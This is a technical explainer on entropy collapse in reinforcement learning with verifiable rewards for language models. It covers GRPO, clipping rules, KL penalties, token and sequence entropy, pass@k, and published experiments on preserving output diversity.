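# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and when explicit diversity rewards are needed

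## How training on checkable answers works, and what entropy measures

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 and the open model DeepSeek R1 were the method's first big successes, and most "reasoning" models since then have relied on it. A well-known side effect, called entropy collapse, is that the model tends to become nearly deterministic early in training, so repeated attempts at a problem come out almost the same.

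The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. Before then, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function and keeps the rest of the set-up. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, gives the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20. The model reasons in text and puts its final answer in a box. A pattern-matching rule extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the submitted function on inputs with known outputs. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the extraction works the same way however the model arrived at its answer.

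### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model, viewed as this distribution over next tokens, is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. A rollout is a complete response sampled during training.

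RLVR commonly uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO is derived from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network about as large as the policy to estimate how well a response is going at each token. GRPO drops that network and instead compares rollouts for the same problem.

At the start of each step, the software saves a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and draws a group of $G$ rollouts from it for each problem in a batch. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per problem. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 16. The checker then gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$. Some systems use rewards of 1 and 0, and others, including DAPO, use 1 and −1, but the next calculation cancels the difference.

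That calculation produces the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of the eight were correct, each correct rollout would have an advantage of only about +0.38, and the single wrong one about −2.65. The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage in absolute value. GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

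When all the rollouts in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. DAPO discards such groups and samples replacements. Lambert reports that many developers also filter problems before training, keeping only those that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. Whether to divide by the standard deviation is disputed. Dividing by it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts agree, so some versions of GRPO leave it out. According to Lambert, leaving it out weakens the signal from hard problems where only one or two rollouts succeed, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

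What remains is to change the weights. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, the algorithm tracks the ratio between the token's probability now and its probability at sampling time:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p^{\text{now}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

The current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives the top probability and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the bottom one, in both cases given the problem and everything the rollout contains before the token. The ratio starts at 1 and moves as the weights change. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to raise an objective, $J$. To compute it, the algorithm evaluates the following expression for every token, averages it over the tokens of each rollout, and then averages the results over rollouts and problems:

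$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The product $\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i$ does the teaching. If the advantage is positive, the way to raise the product is to make the token more probable, and if it is negative, to make the token less probable. Because the algorithm averages within each rollout first, a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. (DAPO averages over all tokens in the group instead.)

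The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum determines when the clipped value is used. Take a token with probability 0.30 at sampling time and the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If its advantage is positive, the objective goes flat once the token's probability passes 0.36, so the token stops contributing to the update. If its advantage is negative, the same thing happens below 0.24. In every other case the token still contributes, including when its probability has moved in the wrong direction and needs to come back. Clipping doesn't strictly cap the probability, which can still change when the optimizer updates the model on other tokens.

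The rule exists because the rollouts came from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the further the policy moves from it, the less those samples reflect the policy's current behavior. If the optimizer makes only one update per batch of rollouts, the ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect. Shao and colleagues trained their model this way, and it is the default in a widely used training library documented on Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page. DAPO makes 16 updates per round of sampling, so its clipping thresholds matter a good deal.

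The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. GRPO estimates the divergence token by token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

which is zero where the two models agree and about 0.19 for a token that the policy has made twice as likely. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. Many later systems dropped the penalty, on the argument in *DAPO* that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Hugging Face's library now sets $\beta$ to zero unless the user changes it. The Chinese-language parameter list of another popular library, verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, likewise has the KL term off by default,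 and gives a default weight of zero to the entropy bonus, an optional term that pays the policy for staying uncertain. Someone who trains with these defaults is optimizing for correct answers and nothing else.

### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. For a policy at one position in a response, with $s$ standing for the problem and the text so far, it is

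$$H(\pi_\theta \mid s) = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where the sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. Say four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms), about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 2.6 tokens. If the leading token rises to 0.97 and the others fall to 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.17. At zero, the next token is certain.

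Token entropy, as researchers in this field report it, is an average of these values. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, write it out for a batch of $N$ responses, the $i$-th of them $T_i$ tokens long:

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} H(\pi_\theta\mid s_{i,t})$$

Sequence entropy applies the same idea to whole responses. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the policy answers a given problem with the complete response $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, then

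$$H_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log p(y).$$

A toy policy shows how sequence entropy and token entropy are related. It generates three tokens, and the first is A or B with equal probability. If the first is A, the other two are certain; if it is B, the second has two equally likely values and the third is certain. The three possible responses have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the sequence entropy is 1.04. The token entropies are 0.69, 0 and 0 in a response that begins with A, averaging 0.23, and 0.69, 0.69 and 0 in one that begins with B, averaging 0.46. Each case occurs half the time, so the average token entropy is 0.35, a third of the sequence entropy.

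Sequence entropy is the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, whereas token entropy is an average over positions, so response length affects them differently. Suppose every response of the toy policy gains 97 tokens of boilerplate, each generated with probability 1. Sequence entropy stays at 1.04, because the policy still chooses among the same three responses with the same odds, but token entropy falls to 0.01.

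Training software normally logs token entropy. Hugging Face's library, for example, records the average entropy of token predictions across the generated responses as "entropy". Yu, Li and Wu (2026) warn in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that people often use "policy entropy" for both token entropy and sequence entropy, although training systems usually report the length-normalized average. Token entropy is the convenient choice because the model already computes the full distribution over next tokens at each position, so measuring it takes little extra computation. Computing sequence entropy exactly requires summing over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ candidates of length 1,000. One can estimate sequence entropy from the probabilities of sampled responses, but most training charts show the token average, and "entropy collapse" ordinarily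 means a fast and lasting fall of that average to near zero. Neither quantity directly counts how many different solution methods a policy has.

### One sample or many

The usual measure of what a model can do in repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ responses and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

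$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized subsets that contain no correct response. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 3$, there are 120 ways to pick three samples, and 56 of them miss both correct ones. That gives $1 - 56/120 = 0.533$. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. Averaged over many repetitions, the shortcut comes out too low, while the formula comes out right. It is still the standard estimator in this literature.

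Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. If one model always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest, and another solves each problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At $k = 10$, the first still scores 0.5, while the second scores 0.999.

Whether this matters depends on what the user can do with ten responses. A programmer with a test suite can run them all and keep whichever passes, as can someone searching for a proof with a proof checker. For them, pass@k is close to the real success rate. A person who reads only one answer gets pass@1, and isn't helped by correct solutions the model might have produced on another try. Chen and colleagues considered both kinds of user. Their best model, an early code generator called Codex-S, solved 37.7 percent of their programming problems with one sample and 77.5 percent when unit tests could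 pick a winner out of 100. Without the tests, choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5 percent, so most of the gain from repeated sampling came from having a checker.

They also found that the best amount of randomness differs between the two goals. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the token distribution at sampling time. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because a large set of samples benefits from variety and its failures are not penalized.

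### What the reward leaves out

The checker gives every correct solution the same reward, so nothing in the reward preserves a second method. Suppose a geometry problem can be solved with coordinates or with similar triangles, and that 45 percent of the policy's rollouts succeed with coordinates, 5 percent succeed with similar triangles, and the rest fail. Within a group, every correct rollout has the same advantage whichever method it uses, so coordinates get about nine times as much reinforcement in total. In 44 percent of groups of 16, no successful rollout uses similar triangles, and an update on such a group can strengthen only coordinates. A policy that ends up using coordinates correctly every time gets the maximum reward, the same as a policy that always succeeds using both methods. The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that would resist this change, and it is often switched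 off. Losing similar triangles would go unnoticed on this problem, but on a harder one where coordinates don't work, a user who draws a hundred samples would get the same failed approach every time.

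## Why token entropy falls during training

When nothing in the training objective maintains token entropy, most of its fall happens within the first few hundred updates, along with most of the gain in accuracy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both for 11 base models, which were pretrained on text but not tuned to follow instructions. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek), and were trained on mathematics or programming problems. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94 and 93 percent.

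### The entropy–accuracy curve

Cui and colleagues plotted accuracy on held-out problems, $R$, against token entropy, $H$, as training went on. A curve with only two fitted coefficients, $a$ and $b$, ran close to more than 200 points:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Accuracy rises as entropy falls, but each further drop in entropy raises it by less. With illustrative values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.65$, reducing entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 0.11 to 0.32, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0 raises accuracy to 0.45. Entropy can't go below zero, so accuracy on this curve can't exceed $b - a$.

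Cui and colleagues used the fit from the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The coefficients changed smoothly with model size, so runs on small models can indicate where a larger model's accuracy will level off. The coefficients also depended on the training data, but three algorithms that compute advantages differently produced the same curve. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains reward by losing entropy, and that more computing power improves performance little once the entropy has run out.

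Any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will lie on a smooth curve, so a close fit between entropy and performance doesn't show that the policy gains performance by giving up entropy. The fit also doesn't show whether a policy kept at higher entropy would reach the same performance ceiling, which depends on what makes entropy fall.

### From logits to entropy

At each position, a language model computes a raw score for every token, called a logit and written $z_a$ for token $a$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

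$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Raising one logit raises that token's probability and takes probability from all the others in proportion to what they had. Differentiating the entropy with respect to a single logit gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H).$$

If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z_a$, the change in entropy is approximately the sum of these slopes times the changes:

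$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\log\pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a$$

The entropy $H$ is minus the average log-probability at the position, so $\log\pi_a + H$ measures how far a token's log-probability lies above that average. This makes the sum a covariance, a quantity that is positive when two things tend to be high together and low together:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

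Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. Cui and colleagues adapted this result from an earlier derivation by Jiacai Liu.

Suppose three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.802 nats. Moving a single logit up or down by 0.5 has these effects:

| Change | New entropy | Actual change | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
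| Raise the 0.7 token's logit | 0.640 | −0.161 | −0.156 |
| Raise the 0.1 token's logit | 0.879 | +0.077 | +0.075 |
| Lower the 0.7 token's logit | 0.942 | +0.140 | +0.156 |
| Lower the 0.1 token's logit | 0.732 | −0.070 | −0.075 |

The top two rows cover tokens in correct rollouts, and the bottom two cover tokens in wrong ones. Penalizing a common token spreads probability over its alternatives, which raises entropy. Penalizing a rare token removes an alternative the policy hardly used and moves most of the freed probability to the leading token. This lowers entropy, so penalties can also contribute to collapse.

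A token counts as common if its probability is above $e^{-H}$, the threshold Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The slope changes sign at this probability, where $\log\pi_a + H = 0$. In the example the threshold is 0.45, so rewarding the 0.2 token also raises entropy. Where the entropy is only 0.17, a token needs a probability above 0.85 to count as common.

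The remaining step is to connect logits to advantages. Let $A_a$ be the advantage of choosing token $a$ at this position, with an average of zero over the policy's choices, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. An ordinary policy-gradient update then changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$. The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the output distribution, changes it by $\eta\,A_a$. Substituting these gives

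$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log\pi_a,\ \pi_a A_a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log\pi_a,\ A_a).$$

In the three-token example, suppose the policy reaches a correct answer 60 percent of the time after the 0.7 token and 20 percent of the time after either of the others. The average success rate is 48 percent, and the advantages (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation) are +0.12, −0.28 and −0.28. Both covariances are positive, and entropy falls. If the 0.1 token instead leads to success 80 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, the advantages become −0.04, −0.04 and +0.36. Entropy then rises until the better token's probability passes the threshold, after which reinforcing that token further lowers entropy again.

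This derivation treats the logits at each position as free parameters. In a real network, all positions share the same weights, so an update for one context also changes others. To test whether the result still holds, Cui and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with unclipped GRPO updates on fresh samples and tracked the covariance, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance was high early on, then settled at a lower level, and stayed positive throughout. Its curve had much the same shape as that of the entropy lost per step.

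They attribute the positive covariance to the pretrained model being fairly well calibrated, so that the responses it assigns high probability tend to be correct. The covariance was also higher on problems that the model solved more often. On hard problems, the most likely continuation is not reliably correct, so training doesn't consistently reinforce tokens that were already likely. Easier problems, where the model has less to learn, therefore push entropy down more.

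*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that is consistent with the later shrinking of the covariance. After GRPO training, the model assigned higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect responses, but the gap between them had narrowed, so its confidence was a poorer guide to correctness than before.

### Which tokens account for the fall

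Cui and colleagues also scored individual tokens, multiplying how far each token's log-probability lay above the batch average by how far its advantage did. At the first training step of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average scores were as follows:

| Tokens, ranked by score | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
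| All | 0.003 |

If the top half of tokens averages 0.152 and all tokens average 0.003, the bottom half must average about −0.146. The net downward pressure on entropy is small because two large, opposite effects nearly cancel. The top 0.2 percent of tokens contribute about 0.006 to the overall average, twice its value, so removing their contribution would make the average negative. This helps explain how Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two remedies from the same paper, can change the entropy curve by constraining fewer than 1 percent of tokens.

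Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, describe the same opposing effects as an "entropy flow". They estimate how much each token's update will change entropy, then total the increases and decreases separately. In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for mathematics, the decreases far exceeded the increases during the first 50 steps, when entropy fell most sharply from its starting value of about 0.25. The two totals then approached balance as entropy leveled off near zero.

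Estimating a single token's effect on entropy accurately requires comparing it with the alternatives at the same position, which the batch-wide score above doesn't do. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.5 and fourteen others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.13, so rewarding the leading token lowers entropy. But in a batch with an average entropy of 0.25, the average log-probability is around −0.25. This token's is lower, at −0.69, so by the batch-wide score it counts as rare, and rewarding it should raise entropy.

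In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost no relationship between the entropy change predicted by the batch-wide score and the actual change, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 on three Qwen models. Their own estimate, which uses the entropy at each token's position, reached 0.61 to 0.72. This is evidence against the batch-wide score but not against the covariance formula, which also compares tokens within a single position.

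For one sampled token with probability $\pi$, the estimate by Hao and colleagues has the form

$$\Delta H \approx -\frac{\eta}{L}\ \mathbb{I}_{\text{clip}}\ \rho\,\hat A\ \pi(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi + H),$$

where $L$ is the total number of tokens in the group and $\rho$ is the probability ratio from the GRPO objective. They identify four governing factors:

- Clipping enters through $\mathbb{I}_{\text{clip}}$, which is 0 if the clipping rule has switched the token off and 1 otherwise.
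- The advantage $\hat A$ sets the direction of the push and, together with the ratio, its strength.
- The token's probability determines whether it counts as common or rare. It also limits the size of the effect, because $\pi(1-\pi)$ is tiny for tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.
- The entropy at the position, $H$, sets the threshold between common and rare, and positions with high entropy tend to change most.

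The last two factors help explain why collapse is fast at first and then slows. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at one position, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 at another. By the formula, rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy about 30 times as much at the first position as the same reward does at the second. When a policy's entropy is near zero, few positions remain where an update can raise or lower it much.

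Hao and colleagues tested the formula's signs by changing the weights of common tokens (probability above 0.8) and rare tokens (below 0.2). They doubled the weight of 10 percent of the common tokens in wrong rollouts in one run, and of 10 percent of the rare tokens in correct rollouts in another. In two more runs, they dropped 10 percent of the common tokens in correct rollouts and 10 percent of the rare tokens in wrong rollouts, respectively. All four runs ended with higher entropy than plain GRPO, as the formula predicts. The formula ignores how an update shifts the logits of tokens that the policy did not sample, which may be one reason its correlation with the measured changes is well short of perfect.

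### Positive advantages, repeated updates and narrow data

Jin and colleagues trace collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. They argue that because likely tokens are sampled most often, reinforcing correct rollouts mostly makes those tokens more likely, while penalizing wrong rollouts mostly makes them less likely. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the negative-advantage tokens, final entropy fell to 0.015. When they left out the positive-advantage tokens instead, it reached 0.88. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar pair of experiments.

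The experiments are persuasive, but frequency alone can't explain them. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the effect of one sampled token that includes the shift in all the other logits. In the example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a small reward of fixed size lowers entropy by 0.141 units if the policy samples the first token, and raises it by 0.332 or 0.321 units if it samples the second or third. The policy samples the first token 70 percent of the time, but rewarding either of the rarer ones changes entropy more, and the average change is exactly zero. For entropy to fall on average, either the rewards have to favor common tokens, as in Cui and colleagues' covariance, or something outside this first-order calculation has to lower it. Clipping is one candidate, since it removes the gradient from different tokens in correct rollouts than in wrong ones.

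Reusing samples can also make entropy fall faster. When GRPO makes several updates per batch of rollouts, all but the first use samples from an older policy. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch with other settings fixed, and final entropy was 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018 respectively. Extra updates raised the reward on training problems, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by less than one point, and pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3 percent. Under a looser upper clipping limit, entropy rose during training and more updates made it rise faster, so repeated updates seem to amplify the existing trend in either direction.

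Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison but found that entropy collapsed about equally fast with eight updates per batch and with one. However, their single-update runs used a learning rate 2.83 times as high to compensate for fewer updates, whereas Jin and colleagues kept theirs the same. The total distance the policy moves therefore probably matters more than the age of the samples. Either way, entropy can collapse without old samples, and the covariance argument doesn't depend on them.

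Entropy falls further when the training set is smaller or less varied. Jin and colleagues built subsets of a 17,000-problem training set, some by random selection and others by a clustering method meant to make them less varied. Smaller subsets led to lower entropy, and clustered subsets led to lower entropy than random ones of the same size, at every size but one. A model trained on 616 clustered problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set, so the additional entropy loss came with no obvious gain or loss in accuracy.

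Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy while it processed prompts and found that entropy also fell on kinds of task outside the training set, though more slowly than on mathematics.

### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Some loss is unavoidable, because a policy that gives correct answers more often must give wrong answers less often. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a limit on sequence entropy. Suppose the policy can realistically reach $K$ correct responses and $M$ wrong ones for a problem, and answers correctly with probability $C$. Its entropy over whole responses is highest when it spreads its probability evenly within each set, which gives

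$$H_{\text{seq}} \le -C\log C - (1-C)\log(1-C) + C\log K + (1-C)\log M.$$

With 10 correct responses and 990 wrong ones, the limit is 6.76 at 10 percent accuracy, 3.09 at 90 percent, and $\log 10$, or 2.30, at 100 percent. If 100 of the 1,000 responses were correct, a perfect policy could keep an entropy of 4.61. How much entropy a policy must lose to become accurate therefore depends on how many correct responses it can produce, and when there are several, its entropy can stay well above zero. The bound is on sequence entropy, but the same logic applies to average token entropy, since a policy with zero token entropy has only one response to each problem.

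An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. When they kept only the updates that their formula classed as entropy-raising, entropy stayed relatively high but reward improved less. Keeping only the entropy-lowering updates improved reward early on, but entropy then fell rapidly and the policy explored less. Learning evidently requires some updates that concentrate probability. Several results contradict the stronger claim that reaching a given accuracy always requires the same loss of entropy.

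Jin and colleagues tried adaptive entropy regularization, which strengthens an entropy bonus whenever entropy drops below a target. When they set the target at the starting level, entropy fell at first, then recovered and stayed near the target. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose above that of the run without the bonus. Some of the other methods they compared had nearly the same accuracy but very different entropy. One method that adds entropy to the advantages finished with an average accuracy of 45.5 percent on the mathematics benchmarks and an entropy of 0.017. Another, which adjusts the weight of positive advantages to hold entropy near a target, finished with 45.7 percent and an entropy of 0.187.

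Policies with similar entropy can also differ in accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared training with eight updates per batch to training with one. Both policies ended near zero entropy, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 45.5 percent with eight updates and 50.1 percent with one. On a different 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.8 and 50.1 percent. Remaining entropy alone therefore did not determine accuracy in these runs. Cui and colleagues had found that changing the algorithm did not shift their curve relating accuracy to entropy, but the algorithms they tested differed mainly in how they computed advantages. Changing how the optimizer uses the samples apparently does shift the curve.

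Methods built on the token-level estimates have improved accuracy while preserving entropy. Hao and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens whose updates would change entropy most, in either direction, and report an average of 48.6 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 44.2 percent for plain GRPO. Xu and colleagues rescale the entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates so that their estimated effects cancel, which raised the score of their single-update version from 50.1 to 52.4 percent. Both groups picked their best checkpoint using scores on test problems, so the absolute numbers are probably somewhat high. But every method in each comparison had the same advantage, and the direction of the result agrees with the AIME experiment.

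Entropy is also a weak predictor of accuracy within training. Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the two on seven benchmarks. The correlations with average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. On a programming benchmark outside the training domain, the correlation was −0.89, so lower entropy went with better performance. In mathematics, the correlations between entropy and pass@64 were all positive, from 0.13 to 0.59, as one would expect if low entropy mainly hurts users who draw many samples. However, correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained.

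Cui and colleagues don't present their law as universal. They fitted it to runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, and they note that other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with different starting models or samples from outside the policy. They attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in these models rather than to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning. When they controlled entropy directly, they found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and accuracy, and they leave open whether an optimal level exists.

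## Clipping rules and limits on a few tokens

Entropy falls through many small updates to the probabilities of individual tokens, so developers can slow the fall by changing which tokens the optimizer can update and by how much. The simplest method changes one number in GRPO's clipping rule. More selective methods restrict only the updates to the few tokens that seem to reduce entropy the most.

### Clip-higher

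*DAPO* reports that entropy dropped quickly in early runs with plain GRPO and that the responses in some groups became nearly identical. It attributes this partly to the upper clipping limit, which applies to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With the usual threshold of 0.2, a rewarded token that starts at probability 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it passes 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping does not restrict its rise. The same is true of every token above 0.83. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

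The remedy, clip-higher, gives the two limits separate thresholds. The lower one, $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, stays at 0.2, and the upper one, $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, goes up to 0.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012, and the difference compounds over rounds of sampling. If the token reaches its limit in every round, it needs 22 rounds to pass 0.5 under the old threshold and 16 under the new one. DAPO leaves the lower threshold alone because a larger value would let training push unlikely tokens down to zero, so the policy would stop sampling them.

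Clip-higher raised entropy in DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, but it accounts for a small part of DAPO's accuracy gain. Adding it to a run that already excluded responses cut off for length raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 36 to 38 percent. The complete system reached 50 percent, and the largest step, from 42 to 50, came from replacing groups whose rollouts were all right or all wrong.

### Why the two limits pull in opposite directions

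Park and colleagues worked out what each limit does to entropy. Their formula is simplest for the natural policy gradient. Let $S_a = -\log\pi_a - H$, which is positive for rare tokens and negative for common ones. The change in entropy at one position is then approximately

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\, d\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[A\,S] \;+\; p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,S \mid \text{low}\big] \;-\; q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,S \mid \text{high}\big]\Big).$$

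Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ measures how often responses reach the position, and $A$ is the advantage. "Low" means the tokens whose probability ratio is below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, and $p$ is the chance that the current policy picks one of them. "High" and $q$ are defined the same way for ratios above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$.

The term $\mathbb{E}[A\,S]$ describes the effect on entropy without clipping, and it equals minus the covariance between log-probability and advantage. The other two terms correct for updates that clipping cancels. At the lower limit, clipping cancels further penalties on tokens that have already lost probability. Penalizing a rare token lowers entropy, so if those tokens are rare, cancelling the penalty leaves entropy higher. At the upper limit, clipping cancels further rewards for tokens that have already gained probability. Rewarding a rare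 token raises entropy, so cancelling that reward leaves entropy lower. Park and colleagues call these effects clip-low and clip-high.

Both conclusions depend on the clipped tokens being rare, which follows from the shape of a language model's predictions. Suppose one token at a position has probability 0.95 and the others share 0.05. If the leading token falls to 0.94, its ratio is 0.99, but the others now share 0.06, so their average ratio is 1.2, which is the upper limit. If it rises to 0.96, the others' average ratio falls to 0.8, the lower limit. A small relative change in the leading token's probability is therefore enough to bring the rare tokens to the limits. On a flat distribution, by contrast, every token is about as likely as the average draw, $S$ is close to zero, and clipping has no systematic effect in either direction.

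Park and colleagues prove the signs for a single update on one sampled token, provided that the leading token is probable enough. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their bound requires the leading token to have a probability of at least 98.7 percent. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model working on grade-school word problems, the leading token had a probability of at least 99 percent at 63 percent of positions before training and at 86 percent after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but not the uncertain ones, where most of the entropy is and where the evidence comes from experiments.

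### Random rewards

One experiment assigns rewards by coin flip, so that they favor no token. The unclipped term then averages zero, as in the earlier calculation where rewards of a fixed size left expected entropy unchanged, and any steady drift in entropy must come from clipping. When Park and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way with both thresholds at 0.2, entropy fell, so clip-high outweighed clip-low. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models, and under other random rewards, such as ones drawn from a normal distribution. Loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one raised entropy, as the formula predicts.

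They repeated the test on a copy of the Qwen model with freshly initialized weights, whose predictions are close to uniform. They had to lower the thresholds to 0.02, because at 0.2 almost nothing was clipped. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by less than 0.0001 whether they used both limits or only one. The bias therefore comes from a pretrained model's lopsided predictions and not from the clipping rule alone.

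Earlier work found that GRPO with random rewards improves Qwen models' mathematics scores but does little for Llama or OLMo. Park and colleagues suggest that such training mainly reduces entropy. This may partly explain the result, but entropy fell in all three model families, so something else must explain why only Qwen improved much.

When rewards are correct, the unclipped term also affects entropy. With the upper clipping limit switched off, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under correct rewards, though more slowly than with the limit on. Clipping therefore adds to a decline that correct rewards already cause.

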